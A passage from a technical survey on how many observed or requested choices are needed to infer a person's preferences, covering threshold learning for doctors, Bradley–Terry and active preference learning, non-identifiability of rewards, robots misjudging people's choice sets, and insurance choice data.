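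(k/m) log(d/k)

where the rate without this assumption is d/m. The error itself is the square root of these, so it still shrinks like 1/√m. With 2,000 features of which three matter, k log(d/k) is about 20, so a learner might need roughly a hundredth as many comparisons.

As with Laidlaw and Russell's unknown subset of features, searching every possible subset takes far too long. Yao and colleagues therefore also analyse a practical method that penalises large weights (an ℓ₁ penalty). Its squared error is of order (k/m) log d if the features are not too strongly correlated, and of the slower order √((k/m) log d) in general.

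The person in their model ignores the other features because she does not care about them. A doctor who ignores the ECG still cares just as much about heart attacks, so an observer cannot learn from the sparse rate how to recover her c.

### Choices that are nearly certain

The constant γ in Zhu and colleagues' bound equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more likely choice in the most one-sided comparison the model allows. If the largest difference in reward is 1, p is 73% and γ is about 0.2. If the largest difference is 5, p is 99.3% and γ is below 0.007. The number of comparisons in the bound is proportional to 1/γ², so it is about 870 times as large in the second case as in the first.

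Some of this increase is real. When the better option wins 99.3% of the time, the worse one wins only one comparison in 150, and without these reversals we can tell that the difference is large but not how large. But the bound overstates the increase. If every comparison had these odds, the maximum likelihood estimate of the difference would need about 30 times as many comparisons as at 73%, because the information in each one is proportional to γ rather than γ².

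The upper and lower bounds of Yao and colleagues also move further apart as choices become more predictable, because the constant in the upper bound grows while the one in the lower bound shrinks. Their rate is tight when the level of noise is fixed, but the bounds give little information about a chooser whose choices are almost entirely predictable.

The doctor's threshold, c, takes fewer decisions to learn when she is more certain. Raising β from 20 to 200 cuts the number needed for an error of 0.01 from about 2,000 to about 200. She sees patients at every level of risk, so some are always close enough to the threshold to make her hesitate, and a narrower range of hesitation locates c more precisely. In the other problem, we want to know how much better one option is than another, and we can't measure that difference if all the comparisons are one-sided.

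Ramdas and colleagues describe how the doctor's rate changes as the hesitation disappears. In one of their models, the person misreads each case by a random amount of up to σ, and the learner knows σ. The error is of order √(σ/m) when σ is larger than about 1/m. Below that, the misreading is too small to affect the rate, and the error is of order 1/m.

### Choices without noise

Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion find the same change in rate, from 1/√m to 1/m, outside threshold problems in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025). Their learner sees pairs of random points from a distribution with an unknown parameter and is told which point in each pair the chooser prefers. The chooser prefers the point that is more probable under that distribution.

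For a bell curve with an unknown centre, each noiseless answer picks the point nearer the centre, which shows which side of the pair's midpoint the centre is on. After m answers, the centre lies between the nearest midpoint on its left and the nearest on its right, just as two patients bound the doctor's c. The gap between these midpoints shrinks like 1/m.

The learner's error shrinks at a rate of only 1/√m when it has the points alone. Adding noisy preferences improves the constant but not the rate. For a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back) with scale 1, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.008 after 1,000 noiseless answers. Without the answers, the error from the same 2,000 points could be about 0.044.

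Noiseless answers speed up learning only if the learner's method relies on the absence of noise. Jourdan and colleagues show that if the learner fits a Bradley–Terry model to noiseless answers, its error still shrinks only like 1/√m. The faster methods require a parameter that agrees with every answer.

All these bounds are on the error in the parameter itself. Jourdan and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order 1/m, so the rate is tight up to a logarithmic factor, though how it depends on the number of dimensions is less clear. They acknowledge that their assumptions are restrictive, and verify them for normal distributions with known spread and Laplace distributions with known scale.

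The d/m rate of Fatemi and colleagues for noiseless inverse optimisation, by contrast, is for wrong predictions, but weights that fit every choice can still leave ties. In their example, the true weights are 1, −1 and 2, but the weights 1, 0 and 0 also fit every choice. Under these second weights, a range of options are equally good, so the weights don't predict which of them the person will pick. Fatemi and colleagues therefore choose weights that stay well away from ties, which extends the rate to predicting the actual choice. They leave noisy choices for future work.

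The table below lists the rates for passively observed choices, without constants or confidence terms. Here m is the number of choices (or rankings), and d is the VC dimension in the rows about rules and the number of weights in the other rows.

| Choice model | Quantity bounded | Rate | Tight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, constant slips (a = 0) | Error in c | 1/m | Yes |
| Threshold, hesitation with exponent a | Error in c | m^(−1/(2a+1)) | Yes, up to logarithms |
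| Maximum score, smooth noise of unknown shape | Error in the weights | m^(−1/3) | Exact for this estimator, but smoothing can beat it |
| Unknown rule, hesitation with exponent a | Extra wrong predictions | (d/m)^((a+1)/(2a+1)) | Yes |
| Unknown class, hesitation with exponent a | Error in c | m^(−1/(4a+2)) | Upper bound only |
| Boltzmann-rational doctor | Error in c | 1/√m | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry, d features | Error in the weights, measured by reward differences | √(d/m) | Yes, for a fixed range of rewards |
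| Rankings of K options | Same as for Bradley–Terry | √(d/m) for fixed K | Yes in d and m, not in K |
| Bradley–Terry, k of d features matter | Square of the same error | (k/m) log(d/k) | Yes, for a fixed level of noise |
| Noiseless preferences between random points | Error in the parameter | 1/m | Yes in m, up to a logarithm |
| Noiseless inverse optimisation | Wrong predictions | d/m | Yes |

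## Does choosing the questions beat watching the decisions?

An observer who takes patients as they come sees mostly decisions that don't narrow the range of possible values for c. When risks are evenly spread, 369 decisions guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in c, but only about seven of those patients have a risk within one percentage point of the doctor's threshold. Robertson and colleagues instead let a machine pick the patients, in a game called cooperative inverse decision theory. In each round, the machine shows the expert a case, she answers yes or no, and the machine updates its estimate of c. At the end, both receive the same reward, equal to minus the distance between the machine's estimate and her true c. She may answer differently from how she would treat a real patient if that brings the estimate closer to her true c.

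The game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. Robertson and colleagues assume that the machine has access to every case's posterior probability q(x) and can find a case at any value of q.

### Six questions instead of 369

Suppose the machine starts by treating every c between 0 and 1 as equally likely. By Theorem 4.1, the best joint strategy is for the expert to answer honestly according to her threshold and for the machine to always show a case in the middle of the remaining range.

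With c = 0.2, the machine first shows the doctor a patient at 50% risk, then one at 25%, and she treats both. She sends home the next two, at 12.5% and 18.75%, then treats one at 21.9% and one at 20.3%. After these six answers, c must lie between 0.1875 and 0.2031, and the midpoint is off by 0.005. In general, the error after n answers is at most 2^−(n+1), so six questions guarantee an error below 0.01 and nine guarantee one below 0.001.

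The proof compares the possible places to split the range. If the machine splits it at a fraction t, the part that remains after the answer has an expected length of t² + (1 − t)², which is smallest at t = 1/2. A counting argument shows that no other scheme does better. Five yes-or-no answers have only 32 possible combinations, so they give at most 32 different estimates. Each estimate is within 0.01 of the values in a stretch 0.02 long, so together the estimates are that close to at most 64% of the range.

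The passive lower bound of order 1/m still holds because it applies to randomly drawn cases. An observer may wait a long time for a patient about whom two similar doctors disagree, but the machine looks one up.

The machine can only ask about patients it has on record. Suppose the hospital has 369 old records with evenly spread risks. The machine can sort them by risk, and the doctor's decision then switches at one of 370 places in the list. The machine can find that place with nine questions, and it then knows everything an observer would have learned from watching her decide all 369 cases. Choosing the questions therefore reduces the number of decisions the doctor has to make, but not the number of records needed. The reduction is largest when patients near the threshold are rare. In the earlier example of an emergency department with few high-risk patients, an observer needed nearly 3,100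 decisions, or five months, to learn a c of 0.5 to within 0.05. If the department has that many records on file, twelve questions are enough.

For a known restricted class, the machine can do the same with the induced posterior q_H in place of q.

### When the doctor slips

A single careless answer ruins plain bisection, because the machine discards half of the range and never looks there again. Probabilistic bisection, an idea from the 1960s, keeps every value of c in play and only changes how likely each one is. If each answer is right with probability α, the machine repeats these steps:

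- It shows a case at the median of its current beliefs, so that c is equally likely to be higher or lower.
- If the answer is yes, it multiplies the probability density of every lower value of c by 2α and of every higher value by 2(1 − α). If the answer is no, it does the reverse.
- It takes the new median as its estimate and as the next question.

(The algorithm that Robertson and colleagues print has the two factors the wrong way round for an expert who says yes above her threshold.)

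The table shows a doctor with c = 0.2 who slips on 10% of questions, so the factors are 1.8 and 0.2. She slips on the third question.

| Question | Risk of the patient shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | treat |
| 2 | 27.8% | treat |
| 3 | 15.4% | treat (a slip) |
| 4 | 8.6% | send home |
| 5 | 12.4% | send home |
| 6 | 14.5% | send home |
| 7 | 17.6% | send home |
| 8 | 23.5% | |

By the eighth question, the machine has moved past the misleading answer and shows a patient on the other side of c. Plain bisection would have shown patients at 50%, 25% and 12.5%, and a wrong answer on the third would have kept its estimate below 12.5% permanently.

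Castro and Nowak describe a variant that is easier to analyse because it asks only about risks on a fixed grid. With slips on 10% of questions, the chance that it ends in the wrong grid interval after m questions is at most 0.8^m divided by the width of the interval. For 95% confidence, it needs 31 questions to get within 0.01 and 42 to get within 0.001. The passive formula requires about 1,100 and 11,000 decisions for the same precision. The advantage remains exponential as long as the slips are independent and their rate stays below a fixed number less than one half.

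### Experts with random thresholds

Robertson and colleagues want one method for several kinds of imperfect expert, so they require only that an expert's chance of saying yes never falls as q rises. Their Lemma 4.3 shows that any such expert behaves exactly like someone who draws a new threshold at random for each case and applies it perfectly. For example, the doctor who slips 10% of the time uses her true c in 80% of cases, a threshold of 0 in 10% (treating every patient) and a threshold of 1 in the other 10%. A group whose members take turns at random also behaves like one expert with a random threshold.

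The machine then looks for the median of these thresholds, the risk at which the expert says yes half the time. The median is c for a doctor who slips, or who hesitates equally on both sides of her threshold, and for a group it is the middle member's threshold.

An expert who hesitates causes a new difficulty, because her answers become less reliable as the machine approaches c and it no longer knows what α to use. The solution, which Robertson and colleagues take from Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation*, is to ask about several cases with nearly the same risk and put the answers to a vote. The machine keeps count of the yeses minus the noes and stops after m answers if the lead in either direction reaches

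√(2m(log(m + 1) − log γ))

The winner of such a vote is wrong with probability at most γ/2, however weak the doctor's inclination. The machine then uses the result as a single, fairly reliable answer in probabilistic bisection.

A vote takes more answers when the patient's risk is close to the threshold. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the doctor is the hesitant one from the earlier example, who has c = 0.2 and treats 73% of patients at 25% risk. A clear-cut patient takes ten answers, the minimum even for a unanimous vote. A patient at 25% risk takes about 60 answers, and one at 21% risk takes about 2,000.

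So how fast the error shrinks can depend on whether we count the different risks the machine tries or the total number of answers. According to Robertson and colleagues' Theorem 4.4, which they credit to Frazier and colleagues, the error shrinks geometrically. In Frazier and colleagues' version, it does so in the number of different risks. It also does so in the total number of answers if the slip rate stays below a fixed number under one half, but not if the doctor's answers approach a coin flip near c.

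Theorem 4.5 covers the case where the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half by at least a constant times |q − c|^a, where a is the noise exponent. Robertson and colleagues average all the risks the machine has tried, giving more weight to those that took long votes, since a long vote suggests that c is near. After m answers in total, the error of this average is at most of order m^(−r) for any r below 1/(2a).

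### How close this comes to the limit

The best possible rate for an active learner is m^(−1/(2a)), up to logarithmic factors, so the method almost attains it. Castro and Nowak proved the corresponding limit for wrong predictions, and Ramdas and Singh state the limit for the threshold itself in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2015).

The limit follows from the two-doctor argument used for passive learning, without the factor p_c w. That factor is the fraction of the time a passive observer gets a patient near the two thresholds, where w is the distance between them. The machine can choose to ask only about such patients, so its evidence after m questions is of order m w^(2a), and w can shrink like m^(−1/(2a)).

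| Noise exponent a | Error when watching | Error when choosing | Answers for a tenth of the error, watching | The same, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/m | exponential in m | 10 times as many | a few more |
| 1/2 | 1/√m | 1/m | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1 | m^(−1/3) | 1/√m | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 2 | m^(−1/5) | m^(−1/4) | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

For every a above zero, choosing the questions reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of order 1/(p_c ε), which can be a hundred at a tolerance of 0.01. But when the doctor is nearly indifferent over a wide range, the number needed is still enormous even after this reduction. Castro and Nowak make a similar point about the exponents, which become almost equal as a grows.

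If the observer knows the formula for the doctor's hesitation, choosing the questions reduces the error only by a constant factor. The error still shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of decisions observed. For the Boltzmann-rational doctor with β = 20, estimating her threshold to within 0.01 took about 2,000 passively observed decisions. It would take about 400 questions about patients right at her threshold, which are the most informative.

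Other active methods reach the limit too. Stochastic approximation moves the next question a little down after each yes and a little up after each no, and typically attains 1/√m when a = 1. Frazier and colleagues prove that their method is slightly slower, but note that stochastic approximation depends on step sizes that are easy to choose badly. The averaging in Theorem 4.5 requires a value for a, but Ramdas and Singh's learner attains the best rate without one. It divides the questions into rounds. In each round it asks about random cases in the current range, finds the threshold that fits best, and halves the range around it.

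### The experiments

Robertson and colleagues first tested their method on three simulated experts. One flipped her answer a quarter of the time, one represented a group with varying thresholds, and one misjudged how much each feature matters. The method selected 30 questions from a fixed set of 10,000 cases and converged faster than passive inverse decision theory for all three experts.

They then used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which record 30 features for each of 569 cases. The simulated experts used a random subset of the features. The table gives the average error in the threshold.

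| Features used | Watching 15 decisions | Watching 30 | Asking 15 questions | Asking 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 25 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 30 | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.047 |

Asking does much better than watching, but doubling the number of answers often changes very little in either half of the table. If the cases had evenly spread probabilities, an observer's average error after watching an expert who used all 30 features make 30 decisions would be about 0.017, but it is actually 0.195. Most of these cases are probably easy to classify, with few probabilities in the middle. That would slow the passive observer and also leave the machine with gaps where it has no cases to ask about. The results therefore show the value of picking good cases from a small file, but not an exponential rate.

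The definition of "error" is a bigger problem. Robertson and colleagues treated the threshold that passive inverse decision theory estimates from the entire training set as the true one. For an expert who ignores half the features, that is the threshold on q that best fits her decisions, and it can differ from her c. So the experiment measures how quickly the machine reaches the passive method's full-data estimate, whether or not that estimate matches her preference.

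### What the machine learns from a restricted expert

The person with c = 0.4 sees only x₁, although the probability q that "yes" is correct is the average of x₁ and x₂. When the machine shows her cases with q = 0.3, the two features add up to 0.6, and x₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. She says yes when x₁ is at least 0.3, which is half the time. Her chance of saying yes rises with q, so she satisfies the condition of Lemma 4.3, and the machine settles on 0.3 instead of 0.4. A passive observer who overlooked the restriction settled on the same wrong value but needed more answers.

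Robertson and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a systematically suboptimal expert can steer the machine to the right threshold by deliberately misreporting some cases. Here she would have to say no to enough cases with q between 0.3 and 0.4, but she can't identify those cases without x₂, which she doesn't see. A doctor who overlooks the ECG doesn't know that her answers need correcting, or by how much. The assumption is reasonable for an expert who understands her own limits and the machine's method. For anyone else, it presupposes a solution to the problem Laidlaw and Russell set out to solve, which is how to recover c from restricted decisions.

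Choosing the questions could help with that problem if the machine asked different ones. (This argument is not from Robertson and colleagues.) Suppose, as before, that c is between 0.35 and 0.65 and the machine doesn't know whether she uses x₁, x₂ or both. It can show her one case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and another with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, both with q = 0.5. If she uses both features, she gives the same answer twice. If she uses only x₁, she says yes and then no, and if she uses only x₂, she says no and then yes. The machine can then find c to within 0.01 with four more questions, spaced by the induced posterior for the features she uses. The total is six questions, compared with about 220 for a passive observer in the same position.

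Bisection on q would never reveal this, because it treats the two cases as interchangeable. Anna and Beth, whose rules differ in one case out of 2,000, are just as easy to tell apart. A passive observer needed thousands of decisions to do so, but the machine only has to show a case on which they disagree.

Large families are harder. If Anna had a hundred possible rivals who each differed from her on a separate rare kind of case, the machine might have to ask about all hundred kinds. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of answers needed for general families of rules under several kinds of noise. In some cases the two bounds match up to logarithmic factors. But they apply to predicting a person's answers, and nobody seems to have worked out the active rate for c itself when the class is unknown.

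### Asking about the hardest cases

Bisection leads the machine to ask about the patients the doctor is most torn about. In Laidlaw and Russell's setting, she already has to decide such cases in the course of her work, but in the game she faces one after another. This may make her answers worse, an effect the simulated experts could not show because they don't get tired or lose confidence. Robertson and colleagues list the lack of experiments with people as the first limitation of their study.

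Laidlaw and Russell raise two further objections to active querying. It is often infeasible, because someone has to stop and answer. People may also choose differently when they read a description than when they act and live with the results, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. Robertson and colleagues see an advantage in having their expert classify examples instead of comparing tables of error rates, which people find hard. This is an advantage over some rival methods, but a doctor who classifies old records knows that no patient is waiting, and so may still choose differently than in practice.

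Knowing q also matters more when the machine searches for exact values. Ramdas and colleagues study a learner who asks for a case at one point and gets an answer about a case up to σ away. Even if the person never slips, the active learner's error then shrinks only like σ/√m, compared with √(σ/m) for a passive learner. With σ = 0.05, 100 answers and every constant set to 1, the errors are 0.005 and 0.022. Choosing the questions still gives a smaller error, but the error no longer shrinks exponentially. If the machine's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, its estimate of c will also be consistently too high or too low.

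### Choosing which options to compare

Researchers who train language models must choose which two responses to show a human judge. Many earlier methods choose the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels. Suppose the confidence interval for the difference in reward is 0.5 to 2.5 for one pair and −0.1 to 0.3 for another. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so it is already clear which response is better, and the judge should compare the second pair instead.

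Their method spreads the questions to minimise the largest ratio of uncertainty to true reward difference across all pairs. It gives a bound on the number of labels needed to identify the better response in every pair, the first for this problem that adapts to how hard the particular set of pairs is. The bound's main term matches a lower bound up to a constant that depends on how one-sided the choices can be. Near-ties dominate the bound, since a difference half as large takes about four times as many answers to detect. As with the doctor, the most useful questions are the ones the judge finds hardest.

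In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) study a learner that only needs to find the best option, in this case the language model that answers each prompt best. After each batch of comparisons, their method shifts the next ones towards the pairs of models whose ranking is least certain. They prove that the loss in quality shrinks at the best possible rate, and on three sets of real comparisons the method needed significantly fewer labels than uniform sampling. The method also corrects for choices that break the Bradley–Terry model. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores fit these preferences exactly, so the method aims for the scores that come closest.

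When choices are noiseless and consistent, choosing the questions again gives an advantage like that of bisection. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ranking K options takes on the order of K² log K comparisons if the pairs are random, and K log K if the learner picks them. Random pairs take longer because the learner can order two neighbours in the ranking only by comparing them directly, and a random draw rarely produces such a pair. Ranking 100 options would take about 25,600 random comparisons on average, while a standard sorting method takes at most 573.

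*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found smaller gains in a more realistic simulation of a person teaching a robot. With random questions, the learner needed 958 answers to bring the share of wrongly predicted preferences down to 10%. It needed 563 when it chose questions for the information they were expected to give, and 413 when it chose questions aimed at the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes. The advantage of choosing questions grew when the simulated person was noisier. It also depended on a flexible model of the reward, because with a linear one the error levelled off above 10% even when the learner asked the best questions.

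## When does collecting more choices not help?

More choices don't help an observer if his estimate is approaching the wrong value, or if several values would fit unlimited data equally well. This happened in two earlier examples, one with doctors whose evidence was conclusive and one with people who made identical decisions for different reasons. In both, the observer could have predicted the problem because he knew the distribution of cases and every rule the person might be using. In practice, he may have only a vague or wrong idea of how the person chooses.

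### Nearly optimal decisions

The restricted-class model makes a specific claim about how a doctor falls short. A cautious observer might prefer to assume less, namely that her rule h is nearly as good as the best one:

R_c(h) ≤ (lowest possible R_c) + τ

for some small τ. Laidlaw and Russell considered this model and rejected it, because it leaves c unidentifiable. Their Lemma C.1 proves that for any positive τ up to 1 and any tolerance ε below 1/4, every method fails on some problem. Its estimate is off by at least ε at least half the time, however many decisions it uses.

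The proof compares two doctors, one with c = 1/2 − ε and one with c = 1/2 + ε. Both treat every patient whose risk is above 1/2 − ε. This rule is optimal for the first doctor. The second should send home the patients between the two thresholds, but they are so rare that treating them adds less than τ to her expected loss. She therefore still counts as nearly optimal, and the observer cannot tell the two doctors apart however many decisions he sees. If he knew that the doctor was fully optimal, he could learn c from the same patients at the usual 1/m rate.

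Suppose patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the observer has watched long enough to know that a doctor treats everyone at 20% or above. If her true loss parameter is c, her expected loss is (c − 0.2)²/2 higher than under the best rule. If the allowed excess is τ = 0.01, c could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.34, so she might think a missed heart attack is twice as bad as a needless treatment or 16 times as bad. The range is this wide even though the allowance is fairly small. For a doctor with c = 0.2, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.08, so the allowance lets her exceed it by at most an eighth.

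To estimate c to within 0.01, the observer would have to assume that the doctor's loss is within 0.00005 of the minimum, or about one part in 1,600. Small errors in her threshold hardly affect her results, so the observer can learn little from good results about where her threshold ought to be.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn if he assumes nothing at all about how well people choose. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. For the doctor who treats everyone at 20% or above, he could propose any of these explanations:

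- She minds a missed heart attack four times as much as a needless treatment, and chooses the best rule for that preference.
- She has exactly the opposite preference, so that she likes missed heart attacks best of all, and chooses the worst rule for it.
- She doesn't care what happens to the patients and follows a habit.
- She cares only about making these particular decisions, and makes them.

All four predict the same decision for every possible patient, so observing decisions for more patients cannot tell them apart. In general, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann call the one-line proof trivial.

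Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity). The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, one in the reward and one in the planner, so the two programs are almost equally long. The third and fourth are close to the shortest possible, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the doctor's behaviour and these two contain hardly anything else.

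A realistic account of a person must also specify details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for something, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but can't prove, that the realistic account is probably longer than the absurd ones. Their results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the argument about the minus signs doesn't need the conjecture, and it is damaging enough because a machine that picked the second explanation would work against the doctor.

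People often agree in their judgments of each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. The restricted-class model contains several. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision always has a lower loss than an incorrect one, which eliminates the second explanation. They also assume that the doctor picks the rule with the lowest expected loss in her class, so she can't be indifferent, and that her loss depends only on the decision and the truth, so she can't care about the decisions for their own sake. These assumptions are reasonable for doctors, but nobody could establish them from a list of patients and treatments.

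When the observer doesn't know the class, the third explanation can return in another form, though neither paper makes this argument. Suppose the observer's family of classes includes one that contains a single rule, "treat at 20% or above". A doctor who considers only that rule will use it whatever her c is, just as the indifferent doctor does. MD-smoothness excludes such a family because it forbids a perfect match that fails at nearby values of c. The one-rule class perfectly matches a fully informed doctor with c = 0.2 but not one with c = 0.21. So MD-smoothness, though it looks technical, also serves partly as a normative assumption.

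### When the robot is wrong about the options

An observer who assumes a particular choice set may assume the wrong one. Freedman and colleagues classified the mistakes a robot can make about a person's choice set and measured the harm from each in simulations. They classified mistakes by how the robot's assumed set overlaps with the person's real one and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. They left out cases in which the person picks something outside the robot's assumed set, because that choice would show that the robot's model was wrong.

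The simulations used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and varying amounts of lava on the way. The true reward was a weighted sum of the lava touched, the time taken and reaching the goal, which was worth 2. The robot had to infer the weights on lava and time. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in her choice set, and the robot updated its beliefs with the Boltzmann-rational model, once using her real choice set and once using a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set, so a negative figure means it did better with the wrong set. Each class had 24 trials.

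| Class | Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's, and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the person's, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's, and others | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the person's, and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. Losses were concentrated in B3, where the average regret was about as large as the value of reaching the goal. Even there, the loss came from a few very bad trials, one of which had a regret of 24.7 and accounted for half of the class's average.

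These disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person could demonstrate only two poor paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that path and several shorter ones with even less lava, so the robot concluded that she preferred long paths with more lava. This can't happen in B2 if the person had at least two options, because the robot's set then also contains the options she rejected, at least one of which is worse than her choice.

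If we swap the two choice sets in an A1 trial, we get an A2 trial with exactly the opposite regret, because the person picks the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order. The theorem is little help to someone building a particular robot, whose mistakes about what people consider will usually be in the same direction. For instance, a designer who lets the robot consider every physically possible path will nearly always overestimate how many paths people consider.

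A realistic bias can cause harm even if it makes a person overlook only one option. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because the word "goal" suggests that a path should end there. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected this path, and the resulting regret was 0.67.

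### Too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider people who steer a robot arm with a joystick, some of whom have disabilities. Suppose a user wants the arm to carry coffee upright, but at best she spills three-quarters of it. If the robot's choice set includes every motion the arm could make, the robot will infer that she wanted to spill the coffee.

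The analysis assumes that the user always picks the best option available to her, and that the set of options the robot thinks she had includes her choice. If that set is too large, the robot can at worst become certain of the wrong reward, because an option she never had would have been better than her choice under the true reward. If the set is too small, the robot can at worst learn nothing, as when the set contains only her choice, which is then the best option under every possible reward.

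The robot can't rely on more demonstrations to reveal the user's choice set, because she is trying to show it good movements. Suppose she could either tilt the cup, for a reward of 1, or turn it right over, for a reward of 0, and chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula with β = 5. After 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen her turn it over. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates alternatives that the user could surely have managed, such as a shakier version of her movement or one that needs fewer joystick commands. In a study with ten students and three tasks, this robot learned a reward closer to the intended one than a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred it.

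The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. Jonnavittula and Losey designed their tasks so that users could not demonstrate what they wanted. The same is true in B2, where Freedman and colleagues also found that a large set did harm. When the person can choose the best option, as in A2, a large set seems to be safe. The simulations don't show which policy is better overall, because the average regrets for A1, A2 and B2 have standard errors of 0.10 to 0.13. The results on confidence do conflict. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too large a set makes a robot overconfident, but in the simulations it tended to make the robot underconfident. The proof assumes choices without noise, so every extra option can only eliminate rewards. If the robot allows for noise, an extra option can instead count against the reward that had looked most likely and leave the robot less sure.

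Underestimating also does better in the invented example with two features. When the person with c = 0.4 saw only x₁ and the observer thought she used both features, he estimated c as 0.3. Now suppose she uses both and he thinks she sees only x₁. She says yes when x₂ is at least 0.8 − x₁, which happens more than half the time once x₁ is above 0.3. The cut-off that best fits her decisions is therefore x₁ = 0.3, where the induced posterior is 0.4, so he estimates c correctly even though his model gets 23% of her decisions wrong. His estimate is exact partly because x₂ is symmetric around its average. In general, it would be off by half the difference between the average of x₂ and its median.

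### Bounds instead of an estimate

Economists have the same difficulty when they can't see the options that shoppers, patients and students choose from. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of what data can establish under weak assumptions, explains that a choice reveals preferences if people consider everything, but reveals nothing about them if the composition of the choice set alone determines the choice. It also points out that the same hidden trait can affect both what people consider and what they prefer. For example, a household that is short of cash may never look at an insurance policy that could leave it with a large bill.

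In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) ask what choices can reveal about preferences if we assume only that everyone considers at least some minimum number of options. They study 111,890 American households that chose a car insurance deductible (the part of a repair bill that the customer pays) from five options ranging from $100 to $1,000. Lowering the deductible from $500 to $250 added an average of $65 to the annual premium but, with an 8.8% chance of a claim, saved an average of only $22. Yet 30% of households chose a deductible of $250 or less. They may strongly dislike risk, or they may never have considered the $500 deductible.

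Suppose each household considered at least three of the five deductibles. At most two are missing from its choice set, so the one it picked must be among its three favourites. The share of households that picked a given deductible therefore can't exceed the share that rank it in their top three, which limits the possible distributions of preferences. The same reasoning applies to groups of deductibles. Barseghyan and colleagues show that a finite list of such inequalities captures everything that can be learned from the data under this assumption.

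They report the results as the amount a household with average risk aversion would pay, beyond the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The table compares their 95% confidence interval with those from two models that assume more.

| Assumption about which deductibles households consider | Extra payment |
|---|---|
| At least three of the five | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, with every set of a given size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
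| At least three, with each deductible having its own chance of being noticed | $211 to $216 |

The last two models also assume that which options a household considers is unrelated to its attitude to risk. Each produces a very precise estimate, but the two estimates are nearly $100 apart on the same data. More households would narrow both intervals without bringing them together. The wide interval would also narrow a little, but only to the range of values that the weak assumption can't exclude.

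That range includes distributions in which a quarter of households are effectively indifferent to risk, so earlier estimates of strong risk aversion may partly reflect options that people never considered. The width of the range depends on the minimum number of options each household is assumed to consider. Three is the largest minimum that fits these data, and if households might consider only one option, their choices provide no information about their preferences.

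To get a single estimate, an economist needs additional information. Barseghyan and colleagues mention direct evidence about what people considered, and variables that affect only what people consider or only what they want. An advertising campaign might affect only what people consider if it draws attention to a product without changing anyone's taste for it. An observer of doctors could also use bounds, reporting both values of c when two fit the decisions equally well.

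### Judges who do not look closely

In the examples so far, a person either considers something or overlooks it completely. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who look at both options but not equally hard in every comparison. His setting is the training of language models, where a judge compares two responses. In his model, the log odds that she picks the first response are

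η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in reward that she would find if she examined everything relevant. The attention multiplier β depends on how much of that difference she notices. The default η covers any other leaning, such as a habit of picking the first response shown or the one in a familiar format. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which η is zero and β is the same for every comparison. Xing motivates the formula with a theory in which people pay a cost for information and buy less of it when it is expensive, but he does not derive it fully from that theory.

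A judge may be split 50–50 between two responses because they are equally good or because one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. A Bradley–Terry learner infers a small difference in reward in both cases, though the second case is often the one that matters for safety.

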